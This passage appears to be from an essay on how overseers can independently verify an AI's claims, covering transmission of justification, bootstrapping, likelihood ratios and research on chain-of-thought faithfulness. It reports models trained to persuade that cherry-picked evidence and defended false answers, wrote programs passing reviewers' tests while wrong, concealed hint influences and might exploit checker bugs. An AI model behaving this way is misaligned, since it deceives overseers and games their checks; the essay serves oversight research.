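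In one version of this experiment, training raised the reviewers' approval of the model's answers by 6 percentage points but barely improved the answers. The reviewers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. An overseer who judged the model's expertise by its arguments would have been badly misled.

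Direct checking also suffered in a second task, in which reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but were still partly wrong, and the reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small by current standards, and reviewers with more time would probably have done better. But a wrong program can pass a few simple tests, whereas training a model to pass Ruth's multiplication could only teach it to find real factors, because no false claim can pass that check.

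Questioning the AI about a doubtful step may not help much either. Hardwig thought that a layperson could raise objections but had to let the expert judge them. Language models often judge objections badly because they tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 questions that every model had first answered correctly. The models often changed their answers when the user claimed they were wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that casually confident challenges were especially likely to make models abandon their answers, whether right or wrong.

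Goldman's calculation also applies when the AI follows the overseer. Suppose the overseer says step 40 looks wrong, and the AI withdraws it. If the AI would have been just as likely to withdraw a correct step after her objection, the withdrawal gives her no evidence that step 40 is wrong. She would do better to ask for working she can check, without saying what she expects it to show.

Checking individual statements may also help an overseer catch an AI that misleads her, although an AI could do so using only true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines conversations in which people and language models tried to persuade someone of a true or a false answer. The persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%), though the true figure could be higher because the judges often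 disagreed about what counted as misleading. Persuaders who misled someone usually also said something false, which an overseer could catch if it was among the things she was able to check.

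## What grounds must an overseer have that do not come from the AI?

Ruth has reason to believe that 83 times 97 is 8,051, and she knows that the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime. Her reason to believe the multiplication is therefore also a reason to believe that 8,051 is not prime. Philosophers call this transmission of justification, where "justification" means good reason to believe something. Transmission can fail even when an argument is valid and the person has good reason to believe its premises. It often fails when an AI argues for its own reliability.

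### Toadstools and twins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives two examples from the philosopher Crispin Wright. In the first, someone learns that Jones accidentally ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. She concludes that he has absorbed a lethal quantity of toxins, and from this that he will soon die. Her justification transmits from the premise about the toxins to the conclusion about his death, because she meets three conditions:

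1. She has justification for the premise, based on some evidence (here, what Jones ate).
2. She knows that the conclusion follows from the premise.
3. She has at least some justification for the conclusion because she has justification for the premise and knows what follows from it.

Wright's other example involves the twins Jessica and Jocelyn, whom a teacher, say, cannot tell apart. She sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that the girl is Jessica, and infers that the girl is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks give the teacher reason to think this is Jessica only if she already has reason to think it isn't Jocelyn. If the teacher knows that Jocelyn is abroad, for example, she already has reason to believe the conclusion, and the argument adds no support for it. If she has no idea where Jocelyn is, the girl's looks don't even support the premise that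 the girl is Jessica.

The argument works if the teacher has seen a passport that identifies the girl as Jessica. The teacher then has reason to believe the premise wherever Jocelyn may be, and this reason carries over to the conclusion. Only the evidence for the premise has changed, so an overseer can't tell whether an argument transmits justification just by reading it, and she also has to ask how she knows the premises.

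Wright's explanation is that evidence often supports a claim only given some background information. For instance, a boiling kettle is evidence that its contents are at about 100°C only for someone who already knows that they are water and that the air pressure is close to that at sea level. She can't then use the temperature to argue that she isn't on top of a high mountain, because she relied on the air pressure to infer the temperature. She could make that argument if she had measured the temperature with a thermometer.

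Transmission is stronger than closure, the principle that someone who has justification for a premise, and knows what follows from it, also has justification for what follows. Under closure, that justification may come from any source. The case of the twins is compatible with closure, because if the girl's looks justify the teacher in thinking she is Jessica, the teacher must already have had a reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. Similarly, an overseer could be justified in believing an AI's conclusion without having learned anything from its argument.

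Jope, in *Intuitive Closure, Transmission Failure and Doxastic Justification*, doubts that closure can be kept so easily. Most people find it obvious that someone can come to know a conclusion by deducing it from things she knows. But if the deduction gave her no reason for the conclusion, it is hard to see how a belief she based on the deduction could be justified.

Transmission also differs from the power to resolve doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, an argument has this power if someone who doubts its conclusion could come to believe it with justification solely by accepting the argument. In the article's example, a man who has been out of touch for years doubts that Obama is president, then resolves his doubt when he finds that CNN and the *New York Times* both say so. The same reports would not resolve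 the doubt of a cousin who distrusts both outlets unless someone first addressed that distrust.

### An AI that vouches for itself

Omar believed the AI about 8,051 because it had been right about arithmetic before. Suppose he asks about its record, and it replies that it has answered 2,000 questions about primes and that a separate program later found only two mistakes. This record, if true, is an excellent reason to trust the AI about primes, but Omar has only the AI's word for it. It supports the AI's reliability only if he already has reason to trust the AI's reports. A copy of the results from whoever ran the program would help him as the passport helped the teacher.

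The AI's report could still be useful to someone who trusts the AI in one respect but not in another. If Omar had independent reason to think that the AI reports its records honestly, but didn't know how good it was at arithmetic, he would learn something new from the figures, though he could not learn from them that the AI was honest.

The AI might instead show Omar 20 of its past answers, each with a pair of factors he can multiply, so that he doesn't have to take its word for any of them. But the AI chose which 20 to show. If only half of its 2,000 past answers were right, it would still have 1,000 correct ones to choose from, so a bad record could produce the same display as a good one. If Omar instead picked 20 at random from the full list, an AI with that record would have less than one chance in a million of all 20 being correct. An overseer therefore has to check whether the AI selected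 the evidence, as well as whether the evidence rests on the AI's word.

The most direct way for an AI to vouch for itself is to say that it is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Thomas Reid compared trying to prove by reasoning that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way.

The philosopher Marc Alspector-Kelly gives a more general account of what goes wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. We can learn something by asking an informant only if she is sincere, but asking her can't reveal whether she is, because she would say she was sincere even if she weren't. Looking at an object to find out its colour also depends on a condition, that the object is lit, but in the dark we would see nothing and notice the problem. We would likewise notice if an AI's faults made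 it produce gibberish, but an AI whose faults produce fluent false reports is more like the insincere informant.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

An overseer can reason in a circle even if the AI never mentions its own reliability. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne's fuel gauge works perfectly, but she has no evidence that it does. When it reads "full," she believes on that basis that the tank is full, notes that the reading matches, and concludes that it was correct. She does this every day and eventually infers from the gauge's flawless record that it is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. Her conclusion is true, but she would have reached it even if the gauge were broken.

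According to Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, an argument that a source is reliable is circular if its premises come from that source and nothing else has checked them. An argument from a track record is fine if something else has checked its premises. Bondy notes that most drivers check their fuel gauges without thinking about it, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank.

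Such checks can make an enormous difference. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, supposes that the gauge has five possible readings. A gauge that gave readings at random would then be right ten days in a row only about once in 10 million tries. If Roxanne had measured the fuel another way each day and found ten matches, she would have very strong evidence that the gauge worked. But she only reads the gauge, so she will record ten matches whether or not it works.

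Imagine an overseer who reads 200 of an AI's answers, finds every explanation convincing, and marks every answer correct. Her log shows a perfect record, but if she would have found explanations of wrong answers just as convincing, it would show the same record for a much worse AI. A track record can justify deferring to an AI only if someone has compared its answers with something other than its own explanations.

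Vogel meant his example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge and Roxanne's reasoning are both reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she can learn that the gauge works in this way. William Alston, who introduced the term "epistemic circularity," accepted a similar result for the senses. People can check what they perceive only by perceiving more, yet he thought that a track record compiled in this way could justify trust in perception, provided that perception is reliable. He also saw the drawback that if gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its track record can show that it is. Alston wrote that this offers "a stone instead of bread" to someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

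Bondy thinks that Alston concedes too much. Many unreliable sources can produce circular arguments in their own favour, so forming beliefs by such arguments is itself an unreliable method, even by a reliabilist's standards. Hilary Kornblith imagines someone with an unconscious knack for using circular arguments only when the source happens to be reliable. Bondy grants that her beliefs might be justified, but he credits her knack rather than the arguments. He compares this to Wayne Gretzky playing well with a hockey stick that is still a bad stick. Some experienced overseers may have a similar knack with AI systems, but finding out which ones do would take independent checks.

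One could try to rule out circular arguments by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. Stewart Cohen discussed a weaker version of this rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the strict version is dangerous. To know that one source is reliable, a person would need a second source that she already knew was reliable, and so on. Because her sources are limited, she would end up knowing nothing. Philosophers have no agreed solution to this ancient problem, but an overseer doesn't need one. She isn't trying to prove that eyesight and arithmetic are reliable, so she can take them for granted and use them to test the AI.

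### Pryor, Silins and real doubt

Some philosophers think arguments like the one about the twins can justify their conclusions. Much of the dispute concerns G. E. Moore's 1939 proof: here is a hand, so there is a material world. Wright holds that seeing a hand justifies believing it is there only if you already have justification for accepting that there is a material world, so the proof doesn't transmit justification to that conclusion. Pryor (2004), in *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?*, holds that the experience justifies the belief on its own, unless there is evidence against it. On his view the proof does transmit justification, and its only weakness is that it can't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion.

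Silins (2005), in *Transmission Failure Failure*, defends a similar argument, in which a zoo visitor reasons that an animal is a zebra and so is not a cleverly disguised mule. The usual objection is that the visitor needs a prior reason to rule out a disguised mule before the animal's looks can give her reason to believe it is a zebra. Silins answers that having a reason to believe something is different from believing it for that reason. Someone who knows that Moby Dick is a whale and that all whales are mammals already has reason to believe that Moby Dick is a mammal. But she may not have connected the two facts, and when she does, she believes it for a good reason for the first time. So a person can still gain something by reasoning her way to a conclusion she already had reason to believe.

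Silins also questions the assumption that the conclusion of an argument must rest on the same evidence as its premise. In his example, Mary and Mike both know, on different grounds, that 243 is divisible by 81 and 3, and both deduce that it is not prime. He thinks it natural to say that they now share a reason for believing this, namely that 243 is divisible by 81 and 3. Similarly, the visitor's reason for ruling out a disguised mule could be that the animal is a zebra, rather than how it looks.

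Silins's point seems right about what people would give as their reason, but it leaves out what an overseer most needs to know, which is where a premise came from. Suppose Mary did the multiplication and Mike got the result from an AI he has reason to trust. Both can say that 243 is not prime because it is divisible by 81 and 3, but only Mary would still have that reason if the AI's word were not evidence.

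The defence helps even less when the overseer has real doubts. Pryor himself thinks a person who doubts her senses would be irrational to believe things just because she seems to perceive them. Simion (2024), in *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, objects that an unjustified doubt can't make it right to resist good evidence, any more than wishful thinking can. If Moore's argument does supply justification, the sceptic ought to give up the doubt.

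Simion has a point about groundless doubts. An overseer would be wrong to reject Ruth's multiplication out of dislike for computers. But overseers often have good grounds for doubting an AI, such as the experiment in which Wen and colleagues found that training made a model better at defending wrong answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright and Pryor agree that an experience doesn't justify a belief when one has evidence that the experience is misleading, or is as likely to be misleading as not. If an overseer has such evidence about an AI, the AI's reports about itself can't restore her trust on either view.

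The remaining case is an overseer who, like Roxanne, has no evidence either way. Nobody doubts Roxanne's gauge, so the problem with her reasoning can't be that it fails to persuade doubters. Wright (2007) notes in *The Perils of Dogmatism* that Pryor proposed his view only for some kinds of perceptual knowledge. Reading an AI's report that a program works is not perceiving that it works, so Pryor's view is also not much help to an overseer in her position.

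Barnett argues that Roxanne's mistake comes at the first step, because she isn't justified in believing the gauge's readings until she has some reason to think that it works. If she were justified in believing each reading without such a reason, it would be hard to explain why she couldn't conclude that the gauge had made no errors, and then that it was reliable.

### What a check is worth

Barnett doesn't think that people should ignore a source they haven't checked. Suppose an AI that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be always right or guessing at random. The chance that its next answer is correct is the average of 100% and 50%, so an overseer should be 75% confident in it. If she thinks it equally likely that the AI always answers wrongly, perhaps to mislead her, the average of the three possibilities is 50% and its answers give her no information.

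In the case without a possible deceiver, the overseer could accept the AI's answers to 100 more questions without checking them and should still be only 75% confident in each. Independently checking even one answer would change this. An AI that is always right is certain to pass the check, and one that guesses has a 50% chance, so one pass raises the odds that the AI is always right from even to 2 to 1. Ten passes raise them to 1,024 to 1.

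This calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying the previous odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence seems.

Suppose an overseer thinks an AI's claim is as likely to be true as false. She reads the argument for it, and it looks right. If arguments for true claims look right to her 95% of the time, and arguments for false claims 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.19. Finding nothing wrong with the argument therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only from 50% to about 54%.

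Now suppose she runs a check that 95% of true claims pass but only 10% of false claims do. The ratio is 9.5, and a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 90%. She would need about 13 arguments that merely look right, all with unrelated errors, to learn as much.

The two tests pass true claims at the same rate, but the second is much better because false claims pass it far less often. A severe check that passes only half of true claims but just 1% of false ones gives still stronger evidence when a claim passes, since its ratio of 50 raises a 50% probability to about 98%. If training an AI to be persuasive raised the share of its bad arguments that look right from 80% to 95%, the overseer's ratio would fall to 1. Bad arguments would then look right as often as good ones, and she would learn nothing from finding an argument convincing.

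The overseer can learn more when an argument looks wrong. With the same figures of 95% and 80%, that happens for 5% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so even odds fall to a 20% chance that the claim is true. Her conclusion also depends on how often the AI's claims of this kind are true. If only one in ten were, a claim that passed the better check would have about a 51% chance of being true.

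The same arithmetic explains why it is useless for an AI to vouch for itself. If it would call itself reliable whether or not it was, the ratio is 1. The ratio could even be below 1. If a reliable AI would sometimes add an honest caveat about its limits and a deceptive one never would, an unqualified assurance should make an overseer slightly more suspicious. Similarly, Silins allows that a cleverly disguised mule would be expected to look like a zebra, so an animal's looking like a zebra slightly raises the chance that it is a disguised mule.

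Goldman's mathematics of agreement implies that a second check raises the odds further only if it can catch something the first one missed. A second check that always agrees with the first adds nothing. If each check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and their errors are unrelated, passing both raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 99%. Many pairs of checks fall in between. For example, if half of the false claims that pass the first check would also pass the second, passing both raises the probability to about 95%.

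Checks can share errors in ways that are hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a passenger on a train to Edinburgh who sees the station sign at Newcastle and, five minutes later, hears from a ticket inspector that the train is not yet in Scotland. The sign and the inspector give her two separate reasons to think she is not yet in Edinburgh. If the inspector had only read the same sign, he would have added very little. Asking an AI to explain its argument again in different words is usually more like hearing from an inspector who only read the sign.

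### Where independent grounds can come from

An overseer's independent ground can start from something the AI gave her, as Ruth's multiplication did, but she needs a check whose result doesn't depend on whether the AI is right.

An overseer's own knowledge is the quickest ground to use, but she may misremember it. Ines relied on Fermat's little theorem, by which certain powers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime. She might recall it backwards and think that a remainder of 1 proves the divisor is prime. If the AI then told her, correctly, that 2 to the power 340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, she would wrongly conclude that 341, which is 11 times 31, is prime. An overseer can also forget where she learned something. If the AI told her about an exemption in employment law last spring, and she now thinks of it as common knowledge, she will be checking the AI against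 its own earlier claim.

An overseer who checks by calculation is harder to fool, but the calculation may test only part of an argument. Multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to confirm that they are factors of 8,051. But if an AI works out the load on a roof beam, an engineer who repeats its arithmetic will get the same result even if the AI used a formula for the wrong kind of beam. She could instead take the formula from a handbook and do the calculation before looking at the AI's version. If she uses a spreadsheet the AI built, she may repeat its error without noticing.

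Observation helps only when things would look different if the claim were false. As Barnett points out, someone who sees a red wall can't tell by looking that it isn't a white wall under red light. An overseer who wants to know whether the AI backed up a database has the same problem if she looks at a status page the AI writes. She would learn much more by restoring a few files from the backup and opening them.

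An overseer can test a claim with an experiment that would probably fail if the claim were false. But the AI may have chosen the test or learned to pass it, as the model did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. She is better protected if she chooses unusual cases after the AI has committed to an answer and looks for the conditions under which a wrong program would be most likely to fail.

Finally, she can rely on a tool or an expert, as long as their errors are unrelated to the AI's. A pocket calculator is a good check on a language model's arithmetic because it works differently. A second language model may share the first one's misconceptions, and so may a human expert who asked the same AI for advice or saw only its summary of the case. In the overtime dispute, the overseer could send the employment lawyer the contract and a description of the job, and ask whether the job is exempt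 before sharing the AI's conclusion.

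## What does an AI's written reasoning give an overseer to check?

An overseer usually starts with what the AI wrote. Many language models reason step by step in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can contain an argument for the answer, a report of how the AI reached it, or both.

### Conclusion, argument and process

Suppose an AI writes: "I divided 8,051 by each prime in turn until I got to 83, which goes into it exactly 97 times, so 8,051 is not prime." In fact it did no such divisions. It used the fact that 8,051 is 90 squared minus 7 squared, which equals 90 − 7 times 90 + 7. The overseer might want to verify any of three things:

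- the conclusion, that 8,051 is not prime
- the argument as written, that 8,051 is not prime because it is 83 times 97
- the process, which the AI describes as dividing by one prime after another

Multiplying 83 by 97 verifies the conclusion and the argument. It reveals nothing about the process, which the AI has misreported.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But the model described its method as the one children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying. That method proves the answer: 6 plus 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and 3 plus 5 plus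 1 is 9, which gives 95. Anyone can check these steps, even though the description leaves out the lookup table.

A right answer can also come with a bad argument. Barez and colleagues describe a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as 16 cm, but uses 13 cm when it adds up the sides, without mentioning the change, and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. An overseer who checks each line should reject this argument. But she can easily repair it, since 25 plus 144 is 169, which is 13 squared, and then use the repaired argument to verify the answer.

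In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations of a model's decision, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached it. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any readable explanation leaves something out. Neither quality is the same as soundness. The school method for 36 plus 59 is sound but not fully faithful, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained wrote plausible arguments for false answers.

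Jacovi and Goldberg worry about cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such cases. The judge can't tell from reading the explanation whether it is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need it.

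An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted, but the highlights would never show what the model relied on.

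*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. Those methods therefore don't describe what the model learned.

### Does the overseer need to know how the AI found its argument?

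To verify a conclusion through a deductive argument, an overseer needs independent grounds for accepting the premises and the steps. Those grounds need not include facts about the AI, so the overseer can verify the conclusion even if the AI gives a false account of how it found the argument. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user can check the evidence for a claim without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it produced the answer. Readers of mathematics routinely check proofs this way, since a published proof rarely records the false starts that led to it.

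A faithful report of an AI's reasoning may still contain no useful argument. If an AI writes, "A professor says the answer is C, so I chose C," that may accurately describe how it chose, but it gives the overseer only the professor's word, passed on by the AI.

Inductive arguments are harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends a supplier because three former customers praised it. The overseer phones all three, and they confirm it. If the AI had read 40 reviews and the other 37 were complaints, its premises would be true but its recommendation would still be bad. So she needs to know how the AI selected its evidence, which is part of the process, as Omar did when the AI chose which past answers to show him. She can avoid relying on the AI's account by reading all 40 reviews, or ten picked at random.

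Faithfulness matters when the overseer wants to know what the AI will do next time. Suppose the AI approves a director's expense claim and writes that the receipts match the amounts. The overseer checks the receipts and finds that they match, so she has verified that this claim is in order. But if the AI approved it because the claimant is a director, it may approve his next claim without any receipts. Her check is therefore not a good reason to let the AI handle the other 500 claims alone.

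An overseer may also need to know which method a model used. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a lookup table may not. The difference matters to someone who wants to rely on the model for 20-digit numbers, though not to someone who only wants to know what 36 plus 59 is.

The overseer could test the AI by submitting a director's claim with a receipt missing. Researchers measure faithfulness similarly, by changing something that should not affect the answer and seeing whether it does.

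### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check the chain of thought for any mention of that influence. *CRoS* (2026) uses a strict version, in which the hints point to wrong answers to questions the model first answered correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

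Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

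In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). This may still have been progress, since Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

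Young then ran a larger experiment with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions. His hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for claims that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

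Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, so three studies of the model produced rates of 39%, 59% and 75%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. Scoring the same texts by a second method raised his overall average from about 70% to 83%. These percentages are therefore better evidence that models leave out influences than of how often a particular model will do so.

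Models also tend to acknowledge an influence in the chain of thought but leave it out of the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. An overseer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its chain of thought.

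Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Their cues were about the user's outlook rather than the right answer. For example, a model might learn whether a user was liberal or conservative before discussing a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as an email chain, and it either stated or implied the user's outlook.

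When answers matched the user's outlook, all 15 models were less likely to write down a decision to tailor the answer if the information came from a tool or if they had to infer it. Matching answers with no such record were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the information came from a tool. Some of these answers may have matched by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to report. The result is still worrying because an overseer knows what she typed but may never have read the emails.

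Instructing the models to report how each source affected their answers did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two sources for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported matches became more common when the information was in the user's message.

### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a hint without misreporting anything, because a readable text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many of their settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the text had influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

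The models also answered each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra tries hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. But "the receipts match" was also true, and it omitted the reason the AI would go wrong next time. An overseer also usually reads one answer, not 16. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and different proxies can disagree.

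Some failures show up without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" At least one of those answers must be wrong, however reasonable the argument for it looks. An overseer can run this check herself by asking a question both ways, and she learns something about the conclusion as well as the process.

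Even a text that omits nothing important may not show which parts influenced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models restart their reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The one about the problem's setup did not change its chance of reaching that answer, but the one about a point's coordinates raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, because the model had found a real error there. Other language models were poor at identifying the influential steps from the text, especially when the final answer was correct.

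An overseer can check an argument without knowing which steps were influential. Du and colleagues mention a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, so no step changes its chance of success. The written argument may still depend on every step. The overseer can usually tell which steps an argument depends on by reading it, and those are the ones to check.

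### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Training a model only to get right answers can make its arguments harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model this way on grade-school maths problems. The model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and became slower and less accurate as training went on.

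Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were legible, meaning clear and easy to check. Their method involves a large model that writes solutions, called the prover, and a much smaller one that scores them, called the verifier. They repeated the following steps over several rounds:

1. They trained the verifier on solutions whose answers they knew to be right or wrong, so that it learned to give the right ones higher scores.
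2. They trained the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that scored highly with the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, they rewarded it for incorrect solutions that scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, returned both models to their starting state, and began again.

The sneaky solutions expose mistakes that the verifier misses, and the next verifier learns from them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a stricter verifier accepts. Ideally, the process ends with a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one that a similar model could produce.

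Only the small verifier had judged the solutions during training, but over the rounds the human contractors also judged the helpful ones faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as legible as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct. But the prover still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

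Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same final answer even if it is wrong. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the original method, which used the same small models, got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

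The translator is "faithful" only in the sense that it keeps the solver's answer. Its text does not have to show how the solver found that answer. An overseer can still use such text to verify the answer, but it would not help her find out why an AI approved a director's expenses.

### More grounds or only more confidence?

A clearer argument helps an overseer if it makes mistakes easier to find, but it can also make mistakes more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues saw signs of the second effect in the sneaky solutions. Early ones often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might be correct except for a single error in turning a sentence of the problem into an equation. The contractors became worse at spotting them over the rounds, though this comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

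The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows why both effects matter. Suppose an overseer thinks an AI's answer is as likely to be right as wrong. With the AI's usual messy text, she accepts 70% of correct arguments and 30% of incorrect ones, so an argument she accepts has a 70% chance of being correct. Suppose clearer writing then leads her to accept 95% of correct arguments. If she still accepts only 30% of incorrect ones, that chance rises to about 76%. But if she also accepts 70% of incorrect ones, it falls to about 58%, even though she would probably feel surer of the arguments she accepts.

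Only tests on human reviewers can show which of these happens with a particular kind of text, but an overseer can ask whether a clearer version gives her anything new to check. The AI gave Ines something new to check when it wrote out the rounds of squaring. The sentence "A routine calculation, which we have carefully confirmed, gives 2,274" would have been easier to read but given her nothing to check.

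## Does a machine-checked proof verify a result or move the trust elsewhere?

When the AI wrote out nine rounds of squaring, Ines could check every line. If it had written nine million, she could not have finished in a working lifetime. She could have given them to a program that only checks arithmetic, but then she would be depending on that program. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what people know when they depend on a computer this way.

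### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Two proofs published in the late nineteenth century turned out to be wrong (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022, *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a long list of cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) gives the number of cases as 1,834. Nobody could work through them all by hand, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

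In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem only empirically, meaning partly through observation, as scientists know the result of an experiment. He thought their argument needed an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably give true outputs. That premise is about a piece of equipment, so nobody can establish it by pure reasoning.

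Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she proved a lemma this morning and use it. She doesn't test her memory first, and her finished proof contains no premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge thought that people may rely on memory in this way unless they have a reason to doubt it, and likewise on a computer that does their own reasoning for them. Appel and Haken understood their program completely. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how, because it did just what they would have done. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent". Appel and Haken did have to test that the machine was working, but on Burge's view those tests were not their reason for believing the theorem.

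An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because verification in the working sense can be empirical, as when Ines checks the AI's arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

Burge lets people trust a transparent program as long as they have no reason to doubt it, but this rule needs more care when an AI wrote the proof. Nobody had designed the four colour cases to get past Appel and Haken's program, whereas a developer may have rewarded an AI for every proof that a checker accepted. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write wrong programs that passed the reviewers' tests, and a model might learn to exploit a bug in a proof checker in the same way. An overseer should therefore want some evidence that the checker would reject an invalid proof designed to pass.

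### An opaque genius with a perfect record

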